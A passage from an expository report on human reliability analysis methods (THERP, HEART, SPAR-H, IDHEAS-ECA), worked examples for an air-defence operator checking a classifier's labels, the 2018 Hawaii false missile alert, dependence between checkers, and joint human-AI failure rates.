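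The technicians also relied heavily on hardware interlocks. The stand that held the weapon had mechanical stops, and it could rotate accidentally only if three independent stops failed or somebody overrode two. Bott considered this very unlikely while the stand was new. But the springs could wear out at about the same rate, and technicians who had never seen a stop fail would be badly prepared when one did. The analysts suggested checking the stops before operations began.

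The study led to several changes, including two that did not depend on an exact probability. The staff revised the plant's procedures, which contained so many warnings, some included only from habit, that the important ones had lost their effect. They also added an instruction to remove hazardous parts from the room immediately after disassembly, which most technicians already did.

Bott also notes that THERP, used properly, generally produces error probabilities of one in 10,000 or higher for each opportunity, and occasionally one in 100,000 where errors are easy to recover from. Any lower figure needs special justification, so the method cannot normally show that a person meets the one-in-a-million limit for a fuze.

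### HEART: one category for the whole task

The British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1986. An analyst chooses whichever of a few generic task types best fits the whole job, rather than breaking the job into small acts. The base probability of error is 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, 0.09 for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention, and 0.02 for a routine, well-practised, rapid task that needs little skill.

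HEART's lowest error probability, 0.00002, is for a person responding to a system command with the help of an automated system that interprets the situation accurately. That could apply to an air-defence operator most of the time, but not when the system mislabels a target. An analyst who used this figure for the consent role would be estimating how reliably the operator agrees with the system when it is correct.

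The analyst then adjusts the base figure for conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, M. It is 17 for an unfamiliar situation, 11 for a shortage of time and 3 for inexperience. The analyst also estimates A, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much of the full effect is present:

HEP = base × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Suppose the analyst treats the air-defence check as a routine, well-practised task and sets A at 0.4 for shortage of time and 0.5 for inexperience. The time term is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and the inexperience term is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the HEP is 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.2. Another analyst might call the check a simple task done quickly, which would make the HEP 0.09 × 5 × 2 = 0.9 under the same conditions. Both descriptions are defensible, and HEART has no test for choosing between them.

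Williams took HEART's multipliers from a review of published research on human performance, so they have some connection to experiments. The analyst alone chooses the value of A. Researchers assembled CORE-DATA, a database of observed error rates, in the 1990s, after HEART was already in use, although *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes HEART as built on it.

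### SPAR-H: two base values and eight factors

A full THERP analysis takes considerable training and time. Researchers at a US government laboratory in Idaho developed a simpler method for the NRC, now called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H). They released it in 1995 and last revised it in 2005, in report NUREG/CR-6883. SPAR-H divides all human tasks into two types: diagnosis, which includes monitoring and deciding and has a base HEP of 0.01, and action, such as pressing a button, with a base HEP of 0.001. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

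The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, each of which has a multiplier. The table gives those for diagnosis.

| Factor | Adverse levels | Favourable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: HEP set to 1; barely adequate: ×10 | Extra: ×0.1; expansive: ×0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: ×5; high: ×2 | None |
| Complexity | High: ×5; moderate: ×2 | Obvious diagnosis: ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 | High: ×0.5 |
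| Procedures | None: ×50; incomplete: ×20; poor: ×5 | Organised by symptom: ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading: ×50; poor: ×10 | Good: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: HEP set to 1; degraded: ×5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: ×2 | Good: ×0.8 |

Each factor also has a nominal level, which leaves the probability unchanged. Most multipliers are the same for action as for diagnosis, but for action, low experience multiplies the probability by 3 and poor work processes multiply it by 5.

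Multiplying several adverse factors can produce a result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore requires a correction. If B is the base value and F is the product of all eight multipliers:

HEP = (B × F) ÷ [B × (F − 1) + 1]

The result approaches 1 as F grows but never passes it.

Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced where the numbers came from. The 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's screening value for a control room crew 30 minutes after the alarm. The 0.001 for action comes from a figure in the 1975 reactor study for operating a switch by mistake, and several THERP tables support it. THERP has no general factor for complexity, so the developers took one from its figures for crews facing several alarms at once. Four alarms correspond to moderate complexity and six to high.

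Some multipliers are supported by less evidence. Those for favourable conditions came from expert judgement, with no direct link to THERP or to measurements. The multiplier for low experience was originally 10 for both diagnosis and action. The developers later reduced it to 3 for action because they judged 10 too severe, but kept 10 for diagnosis, although the nearest THERP figure is 2. For extreme stress, SPAR-H gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.05, while THERP gives 0.25. The THERP handbook notes that data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because it would be unethical to put people through it for an experiment.

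### The operator who must refuse a wrong label

The hypothetical air-defence operator only has to make a diagnosis, because withholding consent needs no physical action. If every factor is nominal, the probability of wrongly approving the engagement is the base value of 0.01. Such an operator would stop 99 of every 100 wrong engagements.

Now suppose that the time is barely adequate (×10), stress is high (×2) and the operator has little experience (×10). SPAR-H defines barely adequate time as about two-thirds of what an average diagnosis needs. F is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 200 = 2.0. With the correction:

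HEP = 2.0 ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2.0 ÷ 2.99 ≈ 0.67

This operator would stop only about one wrong engagement in three. The multipliers come from the 2005 edition, as Boring and Blackman list them, but the result would change a great deal if an analyst made other reasonable choices.

| Conditions assumed | HEP |
|---|---|
| All factors nominal | 0.01 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress, low experience counted as ×2 | 0.29 |
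| Misleading display, all other factors nominal | 0.50 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress, low experience counted as ×10 | 0.67 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress, low experience counted as ×10, misleading display | 0.99 |
| Inadequate time | 1.0 |

The misleading display matters most for the consent role. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading information, and a "hostile" label on a friendly aircraft is arguably a clear example. Since every demand on this operator involves a wrong label, an analyst could argue that the multiplier always applies. The lowest probability of error would then be 0.5, unless some other condition was better than nominal, and 0.01 would be the probability for an operator whose display was accurate.

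The correction rule can make added stress appear to reduce the probability of error. With barely adequate time, low experience and normal stress, only two factors are adverse, so the correction does not apply and the HEP is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.0. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which lowers the HEP to 0.67. A careful analyst would apply the correction in both cases, which gives 0.50 without high stress.

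For an operator in a veto role, the analyst would add the chance of failing to carry out the stop command. Under the same three conditions, the multipliers for action are 10, 2 and 3, which give a corrected HEP of about 0.06 and raise the total to about 0.73. The difference between consent and veto looks small because SPAR-H has no separate category for an operator who is distracted or never looks at the screen, and such inattention is dangerous mainly in a veto role.

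Calculating the probability that an operator will refuse a correct "hostile" label requires a second analysis with a different demand, because subtracting the first result from 1 does not give that probability.

### A reconstruction of the 2018 Hawaii false alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency held an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. One warning officer mistook it for a real attack, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The alert, which warned of an incoming ballistic missile, went to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

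*Human Reliability Considerations from the Hawaii Ballistic Missile Alert Event* (Medema, Blackman and colleagues, 2018) used SPAR-H to estimate how likely the error was under the conditions of that morning. It divided the event into three steps, which were receiving the drill message, selecting the alert and confirming it. The last two each had a diagnosis part and an action part.

Conditions were poor in almost every respect. The agency had introduced new software the month before without training staff on it, and the menu entries for the test and the live alert looked alike. The checklist was vague, and the recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the statement that this was not a drill. For diagnosis, the analysts chose multipliers of 2 for stress, 10 for training, 20 for procedures, 50 for misleading information and 2 for work processes. Their product is 40,000, which gives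 a corrected HEP of more than 0.99.

The paper gives an HEP of 0.43 for each action. The multipliers it lists for action are 2, 3, 5, 10 and 5. Their product is 1,500, for which the correction formula gives 0.60. Leaving out the multiplier for stress gives the published 0.43. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the diagnosis figure was already close to 1, but a reader would have to redo the calculation to find it. Adding the diagnosis and action figures for one step, as SPAR-H prescribes, also gives a total above 1.

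Results so close to 1 are hard to interpret. Before the false alert, the agency had completed 26 such drills successfully. If the chance of a false alert in an average drill had been as high as 0.11, 26 straight successes would have happened only about one time in twenty. Some of those drills, however, took place before the new software arrived. Medema and colleagues acknowledge that the rate would be lower for an operator without this officer's record, which included mistaking earlier drills for real tsunamis and fires. The analysis covers one person on one morning and was done by people who already knew what had happened, so the agency cannot use it to estimate how often to expect another false alert.

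The calculation is more useful for finding the weak point. The confirmation box was meant as an interlock against accidental clicks, and might have worked as one. But the officer who sent the alert clicked deliberately, believing an attack was under way, and the same belief led the officer to answer yes to "are you sure". The agency did not require a second person to approve an alert. The other officers on duty had all heard the word "exercise", and any of them could have refused approval.

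SPAR-H could not represent those colleagues well because it treats a crew as a single operator. Medema and colleagues say that methods of this kind do not account for how team members share or fail to share what they know. They also caution against blaming the officer alone, because the state's internal report emphasised individual fault more than early press coverage of the poor interface did.

### IDHEAS-ECA: failures of thinking and failures of time

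In November 2006, the NRC's commissioners told their advisory committee to work with staff towards a single human reliability model, or at least guidance on which model to use when. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the resulting general framework. The NRC published the version for everyday use, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, in 2022.

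The NRC had two further reasons for a new method. Its analysts increasingly had to assess work outside the control room, such as connecting portable pumps in an emergency, which the older methods did not cover. The NRC also says that many of the older methods lacked strong supporting data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions.

An IDHEAS-ECA analysis starts with a written account and a timeline of the event. The analyst picks out the critical tasks, those whose failure would make the whole response fail, and considers five ways in which each could go wrong:

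- The person does not notice the relevant information (detection).
- The person notices it but misunderstands the situation (understanding).
- The person understands the situation but chooses the wrong response (decision-making).
- The person chooses correctly but carries out the response wrongly (action execution).
- Separate teams fail to work together (interteam coordination).

For the air-defence operator, separate probabilities for each cause of a wrong diagnosis are more informative than a single overall probability, because the causes need different remedies. An operator who fails to see that an aircraft is following a return route needs a better display, while one who sees it and still trusts the label needs different training.

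The analyst assesses 20 conditions, from noise and heat to the reliability of the information. Three of them, the familiarity of the scenario, the quality of information and the complexity of the task, set the base probabilities. The others increase these through weights. The method adds the effects of the weights instead of multiplying them, so weights of 10, 2 and 10 give a combined factor of 1 + 9 + 1 + 9 = 20 rather than 200. Several bad conditions therefore raise the result more slowly than in SPAR-H. Combining the probabilities of the individual failures gives Pc, the probability that the person gets the task wrong for reasons other than time.

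IDHEAS-ECA treats time separately. The analyst estimates a range for the time the task requires and another for the time available, and calculates Pt, the probability that the first exceeds the second. The overall result is:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Suppose an air-defence check takes 50 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the time available averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 10. If both times are normally distributed and independent, Pt is about 0.29. With a Pc of 0.1, the HEP is 1 − 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.36.

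Separating the two terms is useful because Pt counts towards dangerous failure only in a veto role. In a consent role, only Pc contributes to wrong engagements, while Pt contributes to the risk of failing to stop a real missile. An analyst who reported the combined 0.36 for a consent role would overstate the danger to friendly aircraft.

The base values and weights come from a database in which NRC staff collected human error data from many sources and sorted them into the method's categories. The agency plans to update the database with results from operators in training simulators. The values and weights are better documented than SPAR-H's, but someone must still judge whether an error rate from one setting applies to another.

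### Objections and the practitioners' replies

Much of the apparent data in these methods began as expert judgement. A figure could pass from the 1975 reactor study into THERP and then into SPAR-H, in which case agreement between the methods does not confirm that the figure is right. Boring and Blackman themselves say that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid estimates, and that it may be wrong to multiply the factors and treat them as independent, as the formula does. Bott had the same concern about long strings of multipliers, and typically applied no more than one to each THERP figure because the conditions overlap.

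Practitioners reply that a plant or a weapons programme has to make decisions anyway. Bott calls the THERP figures highly uncertain but thinks that in many cases the alternative would have been guesswork with no record of the reasoning. Boring and Blackman recommend checking each result against the plant's history and the views of people who know the work. That is good advice for a refinery or a reactor with years of records, but hard to follow for an air-defence crew that may never have faced a wrong label in combat.

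Hussey and Atchison consider the estimates too inaccurate to prove that a system meets a numerical target, but good enough to rank possible improvements. But even a ranking can depend on disputed numbers. In the air-defence case, better training is as valuable as more time if SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 is used, but much less valuable with THERP's multiplier of 2.

A second objection concerns errors of commission, in which a person does something harmful rather than failing to do something necessary. THERP covers simple ones, such as turning the wrong switch, but has much more difficulty with cases where a person forms a mistaken belief and then acts correctly on it, as the officer in Hawaii did. Hussey and Atchison report that THERP and HEART work well for slips and misapplied rules but are less suited to errors in decision-making. This is a serious gap for a consent role, because approving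 a wrong engagement is almost always an error of this kind.

Method developers have responded by modelling what the person believes. In newer methods, including ATHEANA (1996), analysts search for situations that would make a wrong action seem right, and IDHEAS-ECA has separate categories for failures of understanding and of decision-making. Analysts are now more likely to identify the error, but assigning it a probability remains difficult because there is no fixed set of misleading situations and few of them have ever occurred.

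Bott writes that different analysts' estimates for the same activity can "differ wildly" because they have different ideas of how likely an error is. The Los Alamos team asked other specialists to review its figures for that reason. The developers of SPAR-H hoped that a short list of factors would bring analysts closer together, and the NRC had the same goal, among others, for an earlier member of the IDHEAS family. Researchers have used simulators to test whether any method reduces these differences and whether its predictions match what crews do.

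### Extending the list of errors to operators paired with AI

Most of the methods date from when the machine was a pump, a valve or a fairly predictable computer. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a hazard analysis for listing errors when the machine is an AI system whose output is harder to predict. The method does not calculate the probabilities of those errors.

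The analyst draws the human and the AI as two parallel cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst considers how the AI's output could be faulty. The output may often be unacceptable, or wrong in a consistent pattern. It may vary when the input is the same, or change sharply when the input changes slightly. The system may also fail to show how uncertain it is, or perform badly on cases near the edge of what its designers planned for. The analyst then traces each fault back to its causes and forward to what the person is likely to do.

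Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing order for aircraft. When an extra aircraft asks to land, the system makes a recommendation that the controller does not have time to understand. The controller may accept it anyway. If the system repeatedly makes such recommendations, the controller may instead begin to ignore it, even when its advice is good.

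In an air-defence consent role, an operator who accepts labels without understanding them will approve wrong engagements, and one who has learned to ignore them may refuse correct ones. The same unstable label could cause either error, depending on the operator's past experience with the system. An HEP measured when the system was new might therefore no longer apply a few months later, even if the operator, the screen and the written procedure had not changed.

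Larwood and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, monitoring how often operators accept the machine's advice and looking for unusual patterns. A 100 per cent acceptance rate would not by itself prove that an operator had stopped checking, because the advice might all have been right. An analyst would also need to know how many recommendations were wrong.

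## How the operator's figure is combined with the hardware's

An operator who answers an alarm is one link in a chain. A sensor has to detect the rising pressure, the operator has to respond and a valve has to close. If any of them fails, the protection fails, and engineers describe such parts as being in series. IEC 61508 calls for random human error to be part of the calculation when a person is one of the links. If the failures are independent, the engineer multiplies the chances of success and subtracts the result from 1. With PFDs of 0.01 for the sensor, 0.1 for the operator and 0.01 for the valve:

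PFD of loop = 1 − (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.118

This loop reduces risk by a factor of about 8.5, less than the factor of ten that companies normally claim for an alarm response. For the loop to reach ten with the same hardware, the operator's PFD would have to be about 0.082.

| Change to the loop | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 8.5 |
| Sensor and valve ten times as reliable | 0.102 | 9.8 |
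| Sensor and valve that never fail | 0.100 | 10 |
| Operator twice as reliable, original hardware | 0.069 | 14.5 |

The operator accounts for most of the failures, so better hardware hardly helps. Halving the operator's failure rate would improve the loop more than using a sensor and valve that never failed.

When the target is hostile, an air-defence operator in a consent role is in series with the radar and the missile, because a wrongful refusal stops the defence just as a failed rocket motor would. When the target is friendly, the operator is a second barrier behind the classifier, the software that labels each track, so a wrongful engagement requires both to fail.

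### The operator's miss rate when the machine is wrong

Engineers multiply the chances of failure for barriers in parallel, where harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a classifier labels one friendly track in 10,000 "hostile", and the operator independently misses one wrong label in 100. The system would engage one friendly track in a million.

An operator who sees only the machine's label has little to contradict it and may miss far more. At 67 misses in 100, which was the SPAR-H estimate for a hurried, stressed and inexperienced operator, the system would engage 67 friendly tracks in a million. The calculation that holds in both cases is:

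P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(operator misses the error, given that the machine is wrong)

An operator's general accuracy cannot replace the last term. If ten of 1,000 labels are wrong and the operator agrees with every label, the operator is right 99 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors.

Some methods have no term for a failure by the person making a failure of the automation more likely, or the reverse. For example, Kaber and Zahabi (2016), in *An Enhanced Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method*, propose scoring hazards with a combined reliability for the two. The analyst enters a figure for each and chooses whether to combine them in series or in parallel.

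A person and a machine can fail together even if the person never sees the machine's answer, because some situations are hard for both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, uses a formula that Eckhardt and Lee developed for separately written programs. Let b be the probability that the first party makes an error in a given situation, and t the probability that the checker misses it:

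P(error escapes) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if b and t tend to be high in the same situations. Suppose 1 per cent of friendly tracks are difficult, perhaps because the aircraft has a faulty transponder and is off its planned route. The classifier mislabels one in 100 of these and none of the others, so its overall error rate is still one in 10,000. The operator would miss 90 per cent of wrong labels on difficult tracks and 1 per cent on the rest, an average of 1.89 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives about two wrongful engagements per million friendly tracks, but the true figure is 90, because all the classifier's errors are on the tracks where the operator is most likely to miss them.

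Ghanem proposes measuring this effect by dividing the checker's miss rate on errors the first party actually makes by the checker's miss rate on errors that testers plant independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. In the air-defence example, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.0189, or about 48. A trial in which testers put wrong labels on randomly chosen tracks would therefore understate the operator's miss rate in service by a factor of about 48. The test tracks need to be ones that the classifier itself mislabelled.

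Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, and again found many shared failures, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

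A person and a machine may share fewer weaknesses than two programs do. Ghanem cites research showing that inputs altered to deceive one classifier can also deceive others almost completely. The same inputs measurably affected people only under severe time limits, and the effect was much smaller. This supports using a person as the second barrier, although severe time limits are normal in air defence. Ghanem also warns that a person who sees the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

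### Formulas for dependence

THERP has five levels of dependence between two actions. The formulas give the probability that the second action fails after the first has failed, where k is the probability that the second fails if the two are independent. The last two columns apply the formulas to two people who would each miss one error in 100 if they worked alone.

| Dependence | Formula | Second person fails after first fails | Both fail |
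|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five follow one formula, a + (1 − a) × k, in which a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 per cent. When a is much larger than k, the second person's own error probability, k has little effect on the result. Under high dependence (50 per cent), reducing k from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the result only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

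Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that these percentages never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated a from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. If r is the share of first-action failures that a second failure followed:

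a = (r − k) ÷ (1 − k)

For the eight listed pairs of actions, a ranges from about 20 to 100 per cent, mostly far above THERP's low and moderate levels. These results are preliminary, and each estimate depends on only one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students. The 100 per cent for one pair came from a single student. The list omits pairs with no double failures, which would have lowered the range. The experiment also measured successive actions by one person, who carries the same misunderstanding from one step to the next, so it cannot give a value for two people.

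Hardware engineers face the same problem in the form of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several devices. They often represent it with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a device's failures that would also disable its backup. Take the shutdown valve from the earlier example, with a PFD of 0.0044 when tested yearly, and add an identical second valve on the same pipe. The usual approximation for the pair is:

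PFD ≈ [(1 − β) × λT]² ÷ 3 + β × λT ÷ 2

With β at zero, the pair has a PFD of about 0.000026. Squaring 0.0044 would give only 0.000019, because it ignores that both valves are most likely to have failed just before a test. At a β of 5 per cent, the PFD rises to about 0.00024, roughly nine times as high, and the pair drops from the SIL 4 band to SIL 3. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from shared causes, such as the same corrosive fluid or the same badly trained fitter.

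The β formula and the THERP formulas have almost the same effect. A β of 5 per cent corresponds to THERP's low dependence, and high dependence would be a β of about 50 per cent. The scoring scheme in IEC 61508 gives sensors and valves a β of 1 to 10 per cent, depending on factors such as how far apart the devices are and how much their designs differ. Experts set these values because they had no data to calibrate the scheme, so this part of the hardware calculation also depends on judgement. But an engineer can buy the second valve from another manufacturer and power it separately, whereas two operators usually come from the same training course and look at the same display.

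### Adding a second person

In the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook from Sandia National Labs, Swain and Guttmann describe complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual". They expect dependence to increase as the two people become more alike in status, training and responsibility, and as their tasks come closer together in time and place. They advise an analyst who cannot decide between two levels of dependence to choose the higher.

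Their example is a taxpayer who hands a set of records to an accountant. If the records are wrong but believable, the accountant's return will be wrong too, however good the arithmetic. If the taxpayer and the accountant complete separate returns, their arithmetic errors can be independent, but both returns still contain the false records. An air-defence operator who receives only the machine's label is in the accountant's position. The method of checking also affects dependence. Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to a person who rechecks a column of figures by adding it in the same direction, and low dependence to one who adds it in the opposite direction.

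Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one decision to the next. Time or a new crew may not end it, but information that changes someone's understanding will. In their example, reactor operators could disbelieve instruments showing a falling water level. When the level drops further, the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms sound. Whaley and Kelly consider this new evidence strong enough to treat the operators' next decision as independent of their first mistake.

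They also warn against counting the same influence twice. An analyst who has already raised an error probability for stress and lack of time should not add dependence for the same reasons. An operator's false belief about the situation does justify a further correction. Analysts using the NRC's newer dependency model, part of the IDHEAS family of methods, similarly assess how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

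When several people check the same work in turn, SPAR-H requires the analyst to assign at least moderate dependence to the second checker and at least high dependence to the third, unless the analyst documents a reason for less. If each person, working alone, would miss one error in 100, and the first checker is independent of the worker, the chance of an error getting past everyone changes with the number of checkers as follows.

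| People involved | All independent | With the SPAR-H rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and one checker | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second checker added | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 66,000 |
| Third checker added | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 130,000 |

Under the rule, the third checker only halves the risk. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand over the worker's shoulder. They consider dependence likely if the people know and trust each other and the check involves no form.

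### What the two-person rule prevents

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must turn keys at almost the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The two-person rule is a strong safeguard against one person acting alone. If one officer in 10,000 would launch without orders, and the military pairs officers at random, both officers would be willing in only one pair in 100 million, provided neither persuades the other. The second officer can also catch an honest mistake, such as a misread code.

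The second officer adds no protection, however, when both officers share a false belief. If a commander sends a genuine order because of a false warning, both officers will authenticate it correctly and turn their keys, as their training requires. For this kind of error, the second officer's error has complete dependence on the first's.

The same is largely true of two air-defence operators who must both approve an engagement while watching one screen. Suppose each would miss 67 wrong labels in 100 when working alone, and THERP's high dependence applies. The second operator then misses (1 + 0.67) ÷ 2, or about 84 per cent, of the errors that the first has missed. Wrongful engagements fall only from 67 to 56 per million friendly tracks. If the second operator instead worked elsewhere with a reliable list of returning aircraft, and independently missed one error in ten, wrongful engagements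 would fall to about 7 per million.

Requiring a second approval also makes wrongful refusals more likely. If each operator independently wrongly refuses 5 per cent of real missiles, the pair will refuse almost 10 per cent.

A second approval would probably have changed little in Kuwait, where both people would have had the same information. It might well have stopped the false alert in Hawaii, because the other officers had heard something the first officer missed.

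### How an extra safeguard can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, because of common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error is a fault that disables every safeguard at once, and adding a safeguard can introduce one. For example, a guard who secretly works for thieves can help them past all the other guards. If one guard in 1,000 would do this, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a force of 30 about a 3 per cent chance. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, illustrates common-mode failure with the DC-10 airliner, whose backup hydraulic lines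 ran so close together that a single accident could cut them all.

Social shirking means making less effort because you expect somebody else to catch the problem. Suppose a lone checker misses 10 per cent of errors. When a second checker joins, each relaxes and misses 35 per cent. Even if their misses are independent, about 12 per cent of errors now get past both, which is more than the lone checker missed.

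In overcompensation, people take greater risks because they believe the new safeguard protects them. An air-defence developer might accept a classifier that mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, believing that an operator will catch 99 errors in 100. If the operator did, the system would engage ten of every million friendly tracks. If the operator missed 67 errors in 100, it would engage 670. With the better classifier and no operator, it would engage 100.

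Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated managers adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn adds other possible harms, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cites interviews with guards at US plants as some evidence that these harms were occurring. But he points out that the arguments only show a need to think carefully about the number of guards, and that adding more could still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, whether another operator helps depends on what that person can see and how the others respond.

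### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

A classifier that seldom mislabels a friendly aircraft can still produce "hostile" labels that are mostly false. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of false ones:

P(friendly, given a "hostile" label) = (F × f) ÷ (F × f + H × d)

F and H are the shares of tracks that are friendly and hostile, f is the share of friendly tracks that the classifier mislabels, and d is the share of hostile tracks that it labels correctly. The table assumes that f is one in 10,000 and d is 99 per cent.

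| Share of tracks that are hostile | Correct "hostile" labels per million tracks | False "hostile" labels per million tracks | Share of "hostile" labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The classifier performs equally well in every row. As hostile tracks become rare, the number of false labels barely changes but the number of correct ones falls, so a larger share of the labels are false. In Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

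In the bottom row, the operator's performance determines whether the battery engages mostly hostile or mostly friendly tracks. If the operator wrongly refuses 5 per cent of real threats and misses one wrong label in 100, the battery engages about nine hostile tracks and one friendly track per million. If the operator instead misses 67 wrong labels in 100, the battery engages the same nine hostile tracks and 67 friendly ones.

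Training can lead crews to expect the opposite. In an exercise where half the tracks are hostile, only about one in 9,900 of the same classifier's "hostile" labels would be false. A crew could train for years without seeing a false label, then deploy where nine in ten "hostile" labels are false.

### Scoring people and AI by their joint failures

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) proposes measuring AI safety by joint failure. The paper responds to a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers considered the models unsafe for identifying fewer than 70 per cent of the hazards. Radpour argues that an imperfect model can still make a laboratory safer by catching what a person misses. If the person detects 80 per cent of hazards and the AI 70 per cent, together they miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). If the person is tired and detects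 50 per cent, together they miss 15 per cent.

The combined miss rate is 6 per cent only if the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Given only their separate detection rates, it could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on how far their misses overlap. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the combined rate stays at the person's own 20 per cent. THERP's moderate dependence would give 8 per cent and high dependence 13 per cent.

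The calculation also assumes that the person keeps looking as carefully as before. If the person relies on the AI and detects only 30 per cent of hazards unaided, the pair misses 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.3), slightly more than the person missed when working alone. It also assumes that the person acts on the AI's warnings. Someone who detects 80 per cent of hazards but ignores half of the warnings would leave 13 per cent of hazards unaddressed.

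Radpour acknowledges these problems, calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, and recommends measuring both the correlation and people's willingness to act on warnings. But the paper also states that an AI adviser's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses, and its table contains no measurement of this. Better support comes from a clinical study it cites, in which AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Because the study measured people and AI working together, the remaining errors, about 55 per cent of the original number, already include the effects of any overlap, over-reliance and ignored advice.

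The proposal therefore makes a sound choice of what to measure, provided that testers measure the pair directly. But it treats a false warning as a minor nuisance, which is reasonable for an AI that reminds a chemist about static electricity. In air defence, a false warning can lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

### What hardware and people each contribute

Hardware has the advantage when a designer can define the demand in advance. Pooled records give a failure rate, proof tests limit how long a fault stays hidden, and automatic diagnostics can find many faults within seconds. If diagnostics detect 90 per cent of the shutdown valve's dangerous failures and staff repair them promptly, its PFD drops from 0.0044 to about 0.0004. No comparable background test can detect that an operator has formed a false belief.

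However, a device can only carry out the requirement it was given. Ghanem points out that automatic tools can check a program against its specification but cannot tell whether the specification is right. More reliable processors in the Patriot battery would only have applied its rule about missing IFF replies more reliably. A person can recognise that a rule does not fit the case, telephone another unit, or remember that a flight is due back.

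The ability to diagnose new kinds of fault is the main advantage operators have to set against their higher error rates, and it is almost impossible to include in the calculation because nobody can list the situations that no designer foresaw. Giving operators no credit for it is prudent, but the PFD then leaves out much of the reason for having a person there.

Chemical plants can often use both an automatic trip and an operator. The trip handles the fast, well-understood demands, and the operator is free to shut the unit down early for a reason no procedure covers. An air-defence operator has no option as safe as a shutdown, so one who departs from the rules needs enough time and separate information to have a good chance of being right.

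## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise machines

To calculate how often a supervised system will cause harm, engineers need to know what fraction of the machine's errors the operator misses. These errors are rare in service, but an experimenter can produce dozens in an hour and knows the correct response to each. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s.

### Missing signals on a long watch

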